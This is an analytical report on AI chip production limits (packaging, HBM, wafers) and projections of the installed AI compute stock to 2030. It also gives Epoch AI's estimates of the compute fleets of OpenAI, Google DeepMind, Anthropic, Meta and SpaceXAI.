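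Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items receive 10 to 20% of TSMC's capital budget, and the fabs planned for Taiwan and Arizona include packaging plants. Demand for CoWoS remained strong in October, and TSMC promised customers enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Nvidia has signed agreements with other packaging companies, including SPIL and Amkor.

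Chip output grows more slowly than the supply of packaging wafers because packages are getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC already produces packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages contain more silicon, so the increase in size reduces total computing power, measured in H100e, less than it reduces the number of chips.

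### Memory

HBM was probably the tightest of the three inputs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13 to 14%. If every cost assumption were wrong in the least favourable direction, HBM's share at the end of 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

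Chips are also carrying more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes and the B200 has 192, although their 8-bit speed is the same. That is 114 gigabytes per H100e for the B300 and 76 for the B200, so a given supply of HBM yields a third less computing power when Nvidia builds B300s instead of B200s. Rubin will ease the problem if its memory grows more slowly than its speed. With 288 gigabytes per chip, it would have only 33 gigabytes per H100e.

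The four designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM in 2025 as in 2024, but the HBM market only about doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. The rest of the growth came from their share of the market rising from 66% to 90%. Chinese companies had been large buyers. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024, just before US export controls closed that market. The four designers cannot gain that much share again, so their use of HBM can now grow only about as fast as world production.

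The memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had effectively sold out when Epoch reviewed the market in May 2026, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the ASML extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines those lines need. New memory lines depend on some of the same equipment as logic fabs, and probably take years to build too.

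Memory makers can produce more HBM by converting DRAM capacity. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from such conversions. This raises prices for other buyers, and TSMC said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer products. AI companies also pay more, and suppliers have told some customers that AI servers will cost over 15% more because of memory, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*.

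### The AI 2027 production model

Dean's compute forecast of April 2025 turns these limits into a growth rate. It projects that the total silicon area of chips produced will grow 1.65x a year and their computing power per unit of area 1.35x, so the total computing power produced will grow about 2.25x a year.

The 1.65x comes from packaging and memory. Dean expected raw capacity for each to double every year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He expected wafers to be plentiful until the end of 2027 and then to become the limit, slowing volume growth to about 1.25x a year.

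| Input | Dean's assumption | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | 2x a year | about 1.8x in 2025, 1.6x expected in 2026 |
| HBM supply | 2x a year | 1.9x in 2025, in dollars |
| Advanced wafer supply | 1.15x a year | about 1.5x in 2025, estimated from revenue |
| Silicon for AI chips | 1.65x a year | about 2.2x in 2025, in wafers used by four designers |
| Speed of a Rubin GPU | 6 H100e | 8.8 H100e |

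Packaging has grown a little more slowly than he assumed. But TSMC has largely fixed the low yields in Blackwell's packaging, so his reduction for difficulty may be too large. The HBM figure is harder to judge because it mixes volume and price.

AI chips used more silicon than the model allowed, partly because the designers took a larger share of HBM and partly because they made chips they didn't sell. The 2025 total includes about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia still held at the end of the year and over 600,000 H20s, a weaker chip for China, that went unsold because of US export restrictions. The efficiency assumption looks slightly high for 2025. World shipments grew 2.7x in H100e while the four designers' wafer use grew 2.2x, so each wafer provided only about 1.25x as much computing power, or somewhat more if the unsold chips are left out. Much of Blackwell's speed gain came from using two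 dies per chip, and those dies are made on nearly the same process as the H100. Rubin's move to 3 nm should increase computing power per wafer much more.

The slowdown Dean projects after 2027 now looks too abrupt. AI chips will probably use around a fifth or a quarter of advanced wafers at the end of that year, so more could still be diverted from other products. But 3 nm wafers ran short before he expected any shortage. Volume growth seems more likely to fall gradually, from about 1.65x towards 1.25x, as each additional wafer becomes harder to divert.

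t seems more likely that volume growth will fall gradually, from about 1.65x towards 1.25x, as each additional wafer becomes harder to win from other products.

The timing strongly affects shipments in 2030. If volume grows 1.25x a year after 2027 and efficiency grows 1.35x, Dean's 60 million H100e for 2027 becomes about 290 million in 2030. If volume keeps growing at 1.65x, it becomes about 660 million. A starting figure of 75 million for 2027, which recent growth and Nvidia's guidance suggest, gives a range of 360 to 830 million. All of these are well below the 1.3 billion that 2.5x annual growth would give. Growth could continue at 2.5x until 2030 only if factories expanded faster than the model allows or chips improved faster than 1.35x a year.

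### Epoch's projection of August 2024

Epoch AI used a similar supply model in August 2024 to estimate how large an AI training run could be by 2030. It assumed factories were making 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and would increase output by 5 to 20% a year. That gave a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, of which about 20% would go to data-centre GPUs. Packaging and memory capacity would let GPU production grow by 30 to 100% a year.

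Epoch then assumed that one developer would own 10 to 40% of the chips and use about 80% of those for training. Its median result was 100 million H100e for a single training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. World production would have to be several times larger, at about 500 million H100e if the developer owned a quarter of all chips.

The wafer assumptions have changed most. Epoch based its low growth rates of 5 to 20% a year on TSMC's history from 2014 to 2023, when capital spending rose 15% a year and wafer capacity 8%. It calculated that capacity could grow 27% a year if TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year, and TSMC's 2026 budget raises spending by about that much. Epoch's range now looks too low for the late 2020s, although one year of faster spending growth doesn't establish a trend.

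AI chips are also on course to use more wafers than Epoch expected. Its assumptions implied that GPUs would use a total of 2 to 7 million wafers by 2030. If the four designers' use grows 1.65x a year until 2027 and 1.25x a year after that, they will have used about 7 million from 2024 to 2030. At a constant 1.65x, they would use more than 11 million. Epoch considered it possible that GPUs would dominate TSMC's most advanced processes, as Apple did when it took around 90% of 3 nm output in 2023. It left this possibility out of its main projection, but a forecast made today would have to include it.

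Its packaging assumption has proved more accurate. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have brought it to about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, slightly below what analysts now expect.

### Nvidia's orders to its suppliers

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity indicate how much it plans to produce. They reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that, according to Tom's Hardware.

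| Nvidia fiscal year | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The $203 billion fits Nvidia's sales forecast. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be a little over $400 billion, so growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 to more than $700 billion. At the gross margin of 72 to 73% that Nvidia expects, the goods it sells that year would cost it about $200 billion. Nvidia therefore seems to have ordered most of what it needs to meet the forecast. It has yet to place most of its orders for later years, so the smaller amounts for those years don't suggest that production will fall.

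Nvidia's commitments can't be converted into a number of chips. The company attributes most of the latest increase to multiyear memory agreements, and memory was also the main reason for the previous increase. If memory made up more than half of the $271 billion added in six months, it accounted for over $135 billion, nearly four times the whole HBM market of 2025. Those orders extend over several years, may include other kinds of memory, and could reflect much higher prices. An order doesn't guarantee delivery, and if supply is fixed, any extra memory Nvidia gets leaves less for Google, Amazon or AMD. Nvidia's share of HBM had already risen from 46% to 69% in 2025. The orders matter most for world output where they persuade suppliers to build more capacity, and Nvidia has said it could help finance this with prepayments or other support.

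NVIDIA (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud division will install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and the middle of 2028. That would be about 5 million H100e if all were Blackwells and nearly 18 million if all were Rubins, assuming Nvidia is counting whole chips.

### The risk of disruption in Taiwan

All of these projections assume that TSMC's factories in Taiwan keep running. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," an analyst at the trading platform eToro said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. Packaging begins only about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so shipments would probably collapse within a few months, once companies had used up their stocks.

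TSMC's overseas fabs will reduce this dependence on Taiwan slowly. The company plans five or six more fabs abroad over the next few years, compared with 13 in Taiwan, and wafers made in Arizona also need packaging. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a long interruption in supply would leave each developer with roughly the chips it had when the interruption began.

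## How shipments add up to an installed stock

Chips stay in use for years after their sale, so the computing power available in 2030 depends on every year's shipments until then. The calculation adds one year at a time:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + shipments that have become operational

The retirement rate is the fraction of the stock that owners remove during the year, either because chips fail or because newer ones would make better use of the space and power. The last term counts the chips that data centres switch on during the year, including some sold the year before.

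If chips are never retired and enter use as soon as they are sold, the installed stock equals cumulative sales. Epoch AI estimates that these had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 13 million were sold that year. The count omits chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

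### The weight of the newest chips

Suppose the stock grows by a factor g in a year and nothing is retired. Last year's stock is then 1/g of this year's, and the rest is new:

share of the newest year's chips = 1 − 1/g

When the stock triples in a year, chips added that year make up two thirds of it. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and new chips made up 13 million of the 20 million total, or 65%. More generally, if the stock grows by a factor of g every year, chips more than k years old make up 1/gᵏ of it.

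| Yearly growth of the stock | Sold in the last year | More than 2 years old | More than 5 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 67% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 2x | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 1.5x | 33% | 44% | 13% |
| 1.2x | 17% | 69% | 40% |

This is why Epoch AI doesn't model retirements in its sales database. Leaving them out makes little difference only while the stock is growing fast. If owners scrapped every chip more than five years old, a stock that had been tripling every year would lose less than 1%, while one that had been growing 1.2x a year would lose 40%.

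### Paths to the end of 2030

If shipments grow by a factor r each year from 13 million in 2025, cumulative sales at the end of 2030, in millions of H100e, are:

20 + 13 × (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵)

If shipments stay flat (r = 1), the installed stock reaches 85 million. If they grow 1.5x a year, it reaches about 280 million, and if they double each year, it reaches about 830 million, half of it sold in 2030.

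Sales in 2026 have already ruled out the first two paths. Flat shipments looked too low even before the year began. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sellers, shows Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the total for the companies included. That total was therefore about 4.5 million, an annual rate of 18 million.

Sales were faster still in the first half of 2026. Cumulative sales were about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, and Epoch AI found that they grew 2.6-fold over the following year, to about 31 million. Subtracting the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 leaves about 11 million for the half-year, though rounding could make this wrong by a million or two. That is already most of the 13 million that the flat path assumes for all of 2026. For the year to match the 19.5 million in the 1.5x path, sales would have to fall to about 8.5 million in the second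 half.

Shipments rose in the third quarter. Google's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, and Nvidia's revenue suggests that it shipped nearly 6 million, if a Rubin GPU sells for about twice the price of a B300. Including other designers' chips, the quarter's total was probably between 8 and 9 million. A somewhat larger fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about 30 million, or 2.3 times the 2025 figure. That growth is above the 2x path and slightly below Epoch's trend of 2.5x.

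The next table restarts the calculation from 30 million H100e shipped in 2026 and a stock of 50 million at the end of that year. It still leaves out retirements and deployment delays.

| Shipments after 2026 | Shipments in 2030 (H100e) | Stock at the end of 2030 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 30 million a year | 30 million | 170 million |
| 1.5x a year | 150 million | 420 million |
| 70 million in 2027, then 1.3x a year | 150 million | 480 million |
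| 70 million in 2027, then 1.7x a year | 340 million | 790 million |
| 2x a year | 480 million | 950 million |
| 2.5x a year | 1.2 billion | 2.0 billion |

The 70 million for 2027 assumes the whole industry grows by the 2.3x that Nvidia's sales forecast implies. In the third row, chip spending stops rising after 2027, and shipments grow only because chips improve. In the fourth, factories keep expanding, but more slowly.

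With one more year of data, the flat path has doubled from 85 to 170 million. Dean's forecast of 100 million at the end of 2027 now looks low too, since shipments of 70 million that year would bring the stock to 120 million. The second and third rows have the same shipments in 2030, but the third ends with a stock 60 million larger because its shipments grow earlier.

### From sale to operation

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that builds servers rather than to the cloud company that will run them. The servers then have to be assembled, delivered and installed in a data centre.

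With a one-quarter lag, operational compute at the end of 2025 equals the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September, and with two quarters the 12 million sold by the end of June. In a steadily growing stock, a lag of L years has this effect:

operational compute = cumulative sales ÷ gᴸ

At 3x annual growth, a one-quarter lag reduces the total by 24% and a two-quarter lag by 42%. At 1.5x, the reductions are 10% and 18%. As growth slows, the lag therefore matters less and retirements matter more.

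There is little direct evidence on how long the lag is. Epoch AI relies mainly on statements from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it, and by late 2025 it said it did so "within weeks". These figures leave out any time the chips spend with a server maker before CoreWeave receives them. Epoch's central estimate for the total lag is one quarter, with a range of half a quarter to two quarters.

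On that assumption, Google was running about 69% of the computing power it owned at the end of 2025, and Meta 74%. These figures are model estimates, not counts of idle chips. Google's percentage is lower partly because its fleet was growing faster, so more of its chips were new.

New chip generations can take longer to install. Many GB200 systems that cloud companies had already received sat unused for months in early 2025 because their racks overheated. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin, the system that contains its Rubin GPUs, only in the quarter to October 2026, so it is too early to say whether it will avoid such problems. Rubin probably accounted for just under 2 million of the H100e sold in the third quarter. If those chips took an extra quarter to install, operational compute at the end of 2026 would be about 4% lower.

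An average lag can also mislead. In an extreme example from Epoch, two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running almost immediately. If sales have been tripling every year, assuming a one-year lag for every chip would imply that 33% of the computing power sold is running. The correct figure is 56%, because a third of the newest and largest deliveries are already running.

If uninstalled chips kept piling up, chip sales would eventually fall. Customers may buy chips early to secure their supply, but they won't keep paying for hardware they can't switch on. Epoch therefore takes healthy growth in Nvidia's sales as a sign that the industry has not recently had a severe installation bottleneck.

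If chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, about 40 million of the 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 would be in operation by then. With a two-quarter lag, the figure would be about 31 million. If shipments grow 1.5x a year, 420 million H100e would be sold by the end of 2030, with about 370 million in operation under a one-quarter lag or 330 million under a two-quarter lag.

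### How long chips last

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, though the lifespan is disputed. Failures remove chips gradually. If 3% failed beyond repair each year, 86% would still work after five years, and the 1.5x path would end about 4% lower. If 10% failed each year, only 59% would still work after five years, and the path would end 13% lower. The total falls by a much smaller percentage than the number of working five-year-old chips because most of the stock is young.

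Companies usually spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years in their accounts. Epoch AI assumes six years for Colossus 1, so the $6 billion that xAI spent on it in 2024 becomes an expense of $1 billion a year. The accounting period is a poor guide to when the machines will be switched off, because a fully written-off chip can keep running for the cost of electricity, space and repairs. Rental contracts are better evidence of how long customers expect to use chips, and SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical.

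Rental prices show whether older chips are still in demand. The prices below come from SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey, and the last column uses Epoch's figures for server power.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Rent per H100e-hour | H100e per kW of server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 | $1.30 | 0.78 |
| H200 | $1.60 | $1.60 | 0.78 |
| GB200 | $3.30 | $1.30 | 1.38 |
| GB300 | $3.96 | $1.57 | 1.30 |

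Nearly three years after its launch, the H100 earned as much per unit of computing power as the GB200, and far more than its electricity cost. An H100 and its share of the other computing equipment draw about 1.45 kW, or 1.9 kW if cooling and other overhead add 30%. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.9 kW costs about 15 cents an hour.

Demand for older chips grew in 2026, when GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, whose GPUs are mostly Hoppers, and part of Colossus 2. Rents could fall again if supply catches up with demand, but so far age alone has not pushed these chips out of use.

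### Replacing working chips to save power

A site with no spare electricity may replace chips that still work well, because newer ones can do more computing with the same power. If its servers can draw 100 MW, it can run about 78,000 H100s, or 51,000 GB300s with the computing power of 130,000 H100s. Switching to GB300s would add 52,000 H100e.

It would be an expensive way to add compute, because most of the new chips' capacity only replaces what the owner has removed:

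cost per added H100e = price per H100e ÷ (1 − old chips' H100e per kW ÷ new chips' H100e per kW)

At $17,000 per H100e, replacing H100s with GB300s costs about $43,000 for each H100e gained. An owner with power available elsewhere would do better to install the new chips there and keep the old ones. The case for replacement is stronger with Rubin. Tom's Hardware's estimate for SpaceX's expansion implies 3.6 to 4.1 kW per Rubin GPU, or more than 2 H100e per kW. That is roughly three times the H100's figure, so each H100e gained by replacing H100s would cost only about half more than one added without removing any chips.

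Early replacement doesn't necessarily shrink the world's stock. The owner can sell the old chips to someone with spare power, and the new chips might otherwise have had nowhere to run. Retiring Hoppers early would also have little effect on the 2030 total, because the roughly 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by October 2025 are only 1% of the stock that the 1.5x path reaches. Early retirements would have to include Blackwells to make a large difference.

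The next table shows the paths recalculated with fixed chip lifetimes. If chips last five years, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are no longer in the stock by the end of 2030. If they last four years, the stock also loses the 30 million sold in 2026, and if they last three, it loses everything sold in 2027 as well.

| Shipments after 2026 | No retirements | Five-year life | Four-year life | Three-year life |
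|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 30 million a year | 170 million | 150 million | 120 million | 90 million |
| 1.5x a year | 420 million | 400 million | 370 million | 320 million |
| 70 million in 2027, then 1.3x a year | 480 million | 460 million | 430 million | 360 million |
| 2x a year | 950 million | 930 million | 900 million | 840 million |

If chips last five years, retirements reduce the stock by only 2% on the 2x path and 5% on the 1.5x path. A three-year life would cut the stock by nearly a quarter on the 1.5x path and by almost half on the flat path. Once shipments level off, the stock can't grow beyond annual shipments multiplied by the chips' lifetime. At 30 million chips a year and a five-year life, the stock reaches that limit of 150 million in 2030, and later deliveries only replace chips that are being retired.

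## The compute that the leading developers use now

Developers rent or share many of their chips, so sales records don't show how much computing power each one uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research and for training and running their models, regardless of who owned the hardware.

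| Developer | Fleet (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips × an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips × an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | company statements about two sites |

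Each interval is the middle 90% of the results from a Monte Carlo model that repeatedly draws its uncertain inputs at random, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. OpenAI's and DeepMind's intervals overlap so much that either could have had the largest fleet. These estimates were still the newest on 25 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### OpenAI's power figures

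OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by December 2025. Epoch AI first has to decide whether these figures cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or whole facilities. If they cover whole facilities, cooling and other overhead take part of the power, leaving only 1.1 to 1.7 of the 1.9 GW for the equipment.

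Epoch assigns a 90% chance that OpenAI's total refers to IT power, because technology companies usually quote power that way and because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e. It also allows for rounding and for mistakes in the total itself. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.95 GW of IT power, with an interval of 1.44 to 2.29 GW.

Epoch then estimates which chips used this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. It divides the added power among chip types in proportion to each type's total power draw. For example, if Nvidia sold a million chips that draw 1,500 watts and a million that draw 1,000, then 60 MW of every 100 MW that OpenAI added would go to the 1,500-watt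 chips.

The lag matters because Nvidia began selling Blackwells only around the end of 2024. A longer lag means OpenAI had fewer of them by December 2025, and so less computing power per watt. This uncertainty alone could put the fleet's efficiency 17% below the central estimate or 16% above it.

### H100e per gigawatt

To get the power draw of each chip, Epoch AI divides the power of a complete server by its number of GPUs. That gives 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200. It then multiplies by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment, such as network switches, though this factor could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35. The conversion is then:

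H100e per GW = 1 billion watts ÷ watts per chip × H100e per chip

| Chips | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 W | 1 | 690,000 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210,000 |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140,000 |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 750,000 |
| Mixed Nvidia fleet, end of 2025 | 1,710 W | 1.62 | 945,000 |

The mixed fleet has 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. Together, these draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts and provide 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or about 945,000 H100e per gigawatt. OpenAI's real fleet also includes some A100s, the generation before the H100, which bring the average down to about 890,000. Multiplying that by 1.95 GW gives the estimate of 1.74 million H100e.

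Without information about the chips, the power figure would give a much less precise estimate of compute. A 1.9 GW fleet would amount to 1.3 million H100e if it were all H100s, and 2.3 million if it were all GB200s.

### A check from OpenAI's cloud spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast it was spending at the end of each year, and converts the result with rental prices:

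H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025 (interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), only 6% less than the power method. If OpenAI's spending rose smoothly, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of December, or about $1.70 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis found lower prices that August, $1.30 to $1.60, but some of OpenAI's contracts probably date from when chips cost more to rent.

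The spending estimate also supports reading OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power, because the other reading gives a fleet smaller than the low end of that estimate's interval. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives about 385,000. Epoch prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, whereas the spending method requires converting annual spending into a year-end rate and dividing it by an uncertain price.

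### Anthropic

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, so the estimate of its fleet starts from a figure of 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which OpenAI gave in an April 2026 memo to its own investors. Both companies were preparing to go public (Quartz, 2026), so OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Anthropic's reply, quoted in part in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, mentioned a new deal with Google and Broadcom but didn't give a different figure.

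Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's power use ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of that power and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs used the rest, which gives an average of 865,000 H100e per gigawatt. The mix has little effect on the estimated compute, which falls only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million H100e when Trainium2's share of the power rises from 20% to 80%.

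Better evidence comes from Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to build data centres for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus had 470,000 H100e and drew over 600 MW. A site in Mississippi had about 200,000 H100e more, probably used only by Anthropic. Epoch concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips at these two sites, plus the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. A total of around a million H100e is therefore plausible even without OpenAI's memo.

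Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That is 45% of OpenAI's reported cloud bill, although Anthropic had 74% as much power as OpenAI according to OpenAI's memo. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, because Anthropic's spending rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5 billion in the second, and reached about $3 billion a quarter by early 2026. That latest rate is $12 billion a year, which would rent 1.05 million H100e at $1.30 per H100e-hour, well within Epoch's interval.

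### Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs

For Google and Meta, the hard part is deciding how much of the company's compute belongs to its AI lab. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud that year. But Google Cloud also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models, so Epoch estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

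DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% of Cloud + 50% × 57% of everything else = 46%

The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesses, with ranges of 20 to 61% and 40 to 81% respectively. The Cloud share is probably not much higher than 35%, because Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic does, and Anthropic probably used under a million H100e to serve all its customers.

Alphabet's spending outside Google Cloud gives some indication of how much compute Google DeepMind uses. In 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion on a category that it says consists mainly of shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. DeepMind also pays less for each H100e because it uses Google's own TPUs.

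SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took up about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about Cloud, because together they would leave only about 10% for consumer use of Gemini, advertising, search, maps and everything else outside Cloud.

Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, but it also uses AI chips for the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Analysts said in mid-2025 that the recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta then hired heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs and promised the labs "industry-leading levels of compute".

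Epoch assigns the labs 52% of the running chips, with a range of 33 to 81%, and calls this estimate "vibe-sy". It adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have been renting, though there is a fair chance that none of Meta's big cloud contracts had started by December.

### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's fleet is the smallest of the five and the easiest to count, because SpaceX has given chip numbers for its sites. Epoch AI counts 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1, or 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 adds 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. Rented chips and smaller sites probably bring the total to a little over 600,000 H100e.

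The main uncertainty is when the second phase of Colossus 2 started running. Satellite images suggest it wasn't yet operating in January 2026. But Epoch's documentation gives a one-in-three chance that part of it was running in December, and uses a slightly higher median of 635,000 H100e.

### Models served through other companies' clouds

Epoch AI follows each developer's own accounting when deciding whether to count the chips that run its models on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's platforms, so it treats OpenAI and Anthropic differently.

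Epoch doesn't count the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models as part of OpenAI's fleet, because OpenAI didn't pay for them and received only 20% of the revenue. Since April 2026 it has received none. Including these chips might increase the fleet by as much as 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell its models, and records all of the sales as its own revenue. Epoch therefore counts this compute as Anthropic's, and estimates that it was roughly 10% of the company's total in 2025. The estimate starts from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies as their share of sales. If they receive 20 to 40% of each sale, the sales came to about $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Those sales accounted for a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute, because most of it went to research.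 For DeepMind, Epoch includes the compute that runs Gemini models for businesses through Google Cloud.

Epoch treats cloud-hosted models differently for OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes OpenAI's lead look smaller. It estimates that OpenAI has 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Leaving cloud-hosted models out for both companies raises the ratio to 1.6, and including them for both raises it to as much as 1.8.

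OpenAI has a larger fleet than Anthropic, but its lead in research compute may be smaller. In 2025 it divided its compute about equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. If it already divided its fleet that way at the end of 2025, it had nearly 800,000 H100e for those purposes, compared with about 870,000 for OpenAI's research.

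### Growth in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It grew 3.7x in the first year and 4.5x in the second, or about 17x overall. Power roughly tripled each year, and the rest of the growth came from more efficient chips. Each gigawatt that OpenAI added in 2024 provided about 710,000 H100e, close to what a fleet of H100s provides. Each gigawatt added in 2025 provided 1.04 million, which suggests that Blackwell chips used about 70% of the new power.

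The growth rate for 2024 is uncertain because OpenAI rounded its figures. "0.2 GW" could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so power could have grown between 2.2x and 4.3x that year. Rounding hardly affects the growth rate for 2025, but the spending method puts it at only 3.2x because it starts from a larger fleet at the end of 2024.

Epoch AI also estimated the other fleets for the end of 2024:

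| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | 90% interval | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 5.7x |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 3.0x |

The five fleets together grew about 4.2x in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Anthropic's 5.7x compares a 2024 estimate based on spending with a 2025 estimate based on power, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. Using the spending-based estimate of 1.05 million for the end of 2025 gives 5x, still the fastest growth of the five. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta mostly reflect the growth of their parent companies' fleets, because Epoch had little evidence on how the labs' shares changed.

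### The fleets at the end of 2026

Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a web summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, gives the same range and seems to include partner-operated capacity. If so, its figures aren't quite comparable with the 1.9 GW and 1.4 GW for 2025.

To reach 5 to 6 GW, OpenAI would have to add 3.1 to 4.1 GW in a year. If all the new chips were GB300s, its fleet would reach 5.3 to 6.4 million H100e, or 3.0 to 3.7 times the 2025 figure. Epoch expected about 4 times. Reaching that would require many of the new chips to be more efficient than Blackwells, but Rubin, the next generation, has only just begun to ship.

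OpenAI's budget implies a similar total. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it would reach an annual rate of about $83 billion by the end of December. That would rent 5.6 million H100e at $1.70 an hour, or 4.3 million if OpenAI paid 30% more, in line with the rise in GPU rents in 2026. The figure is probably closer to 5.6 million, because long contracts protect much of the fleet from price rises.

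OpenAI has also said that it reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States years early. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days. The announcement therefore describes contracted capacity rather than capacity in operation.

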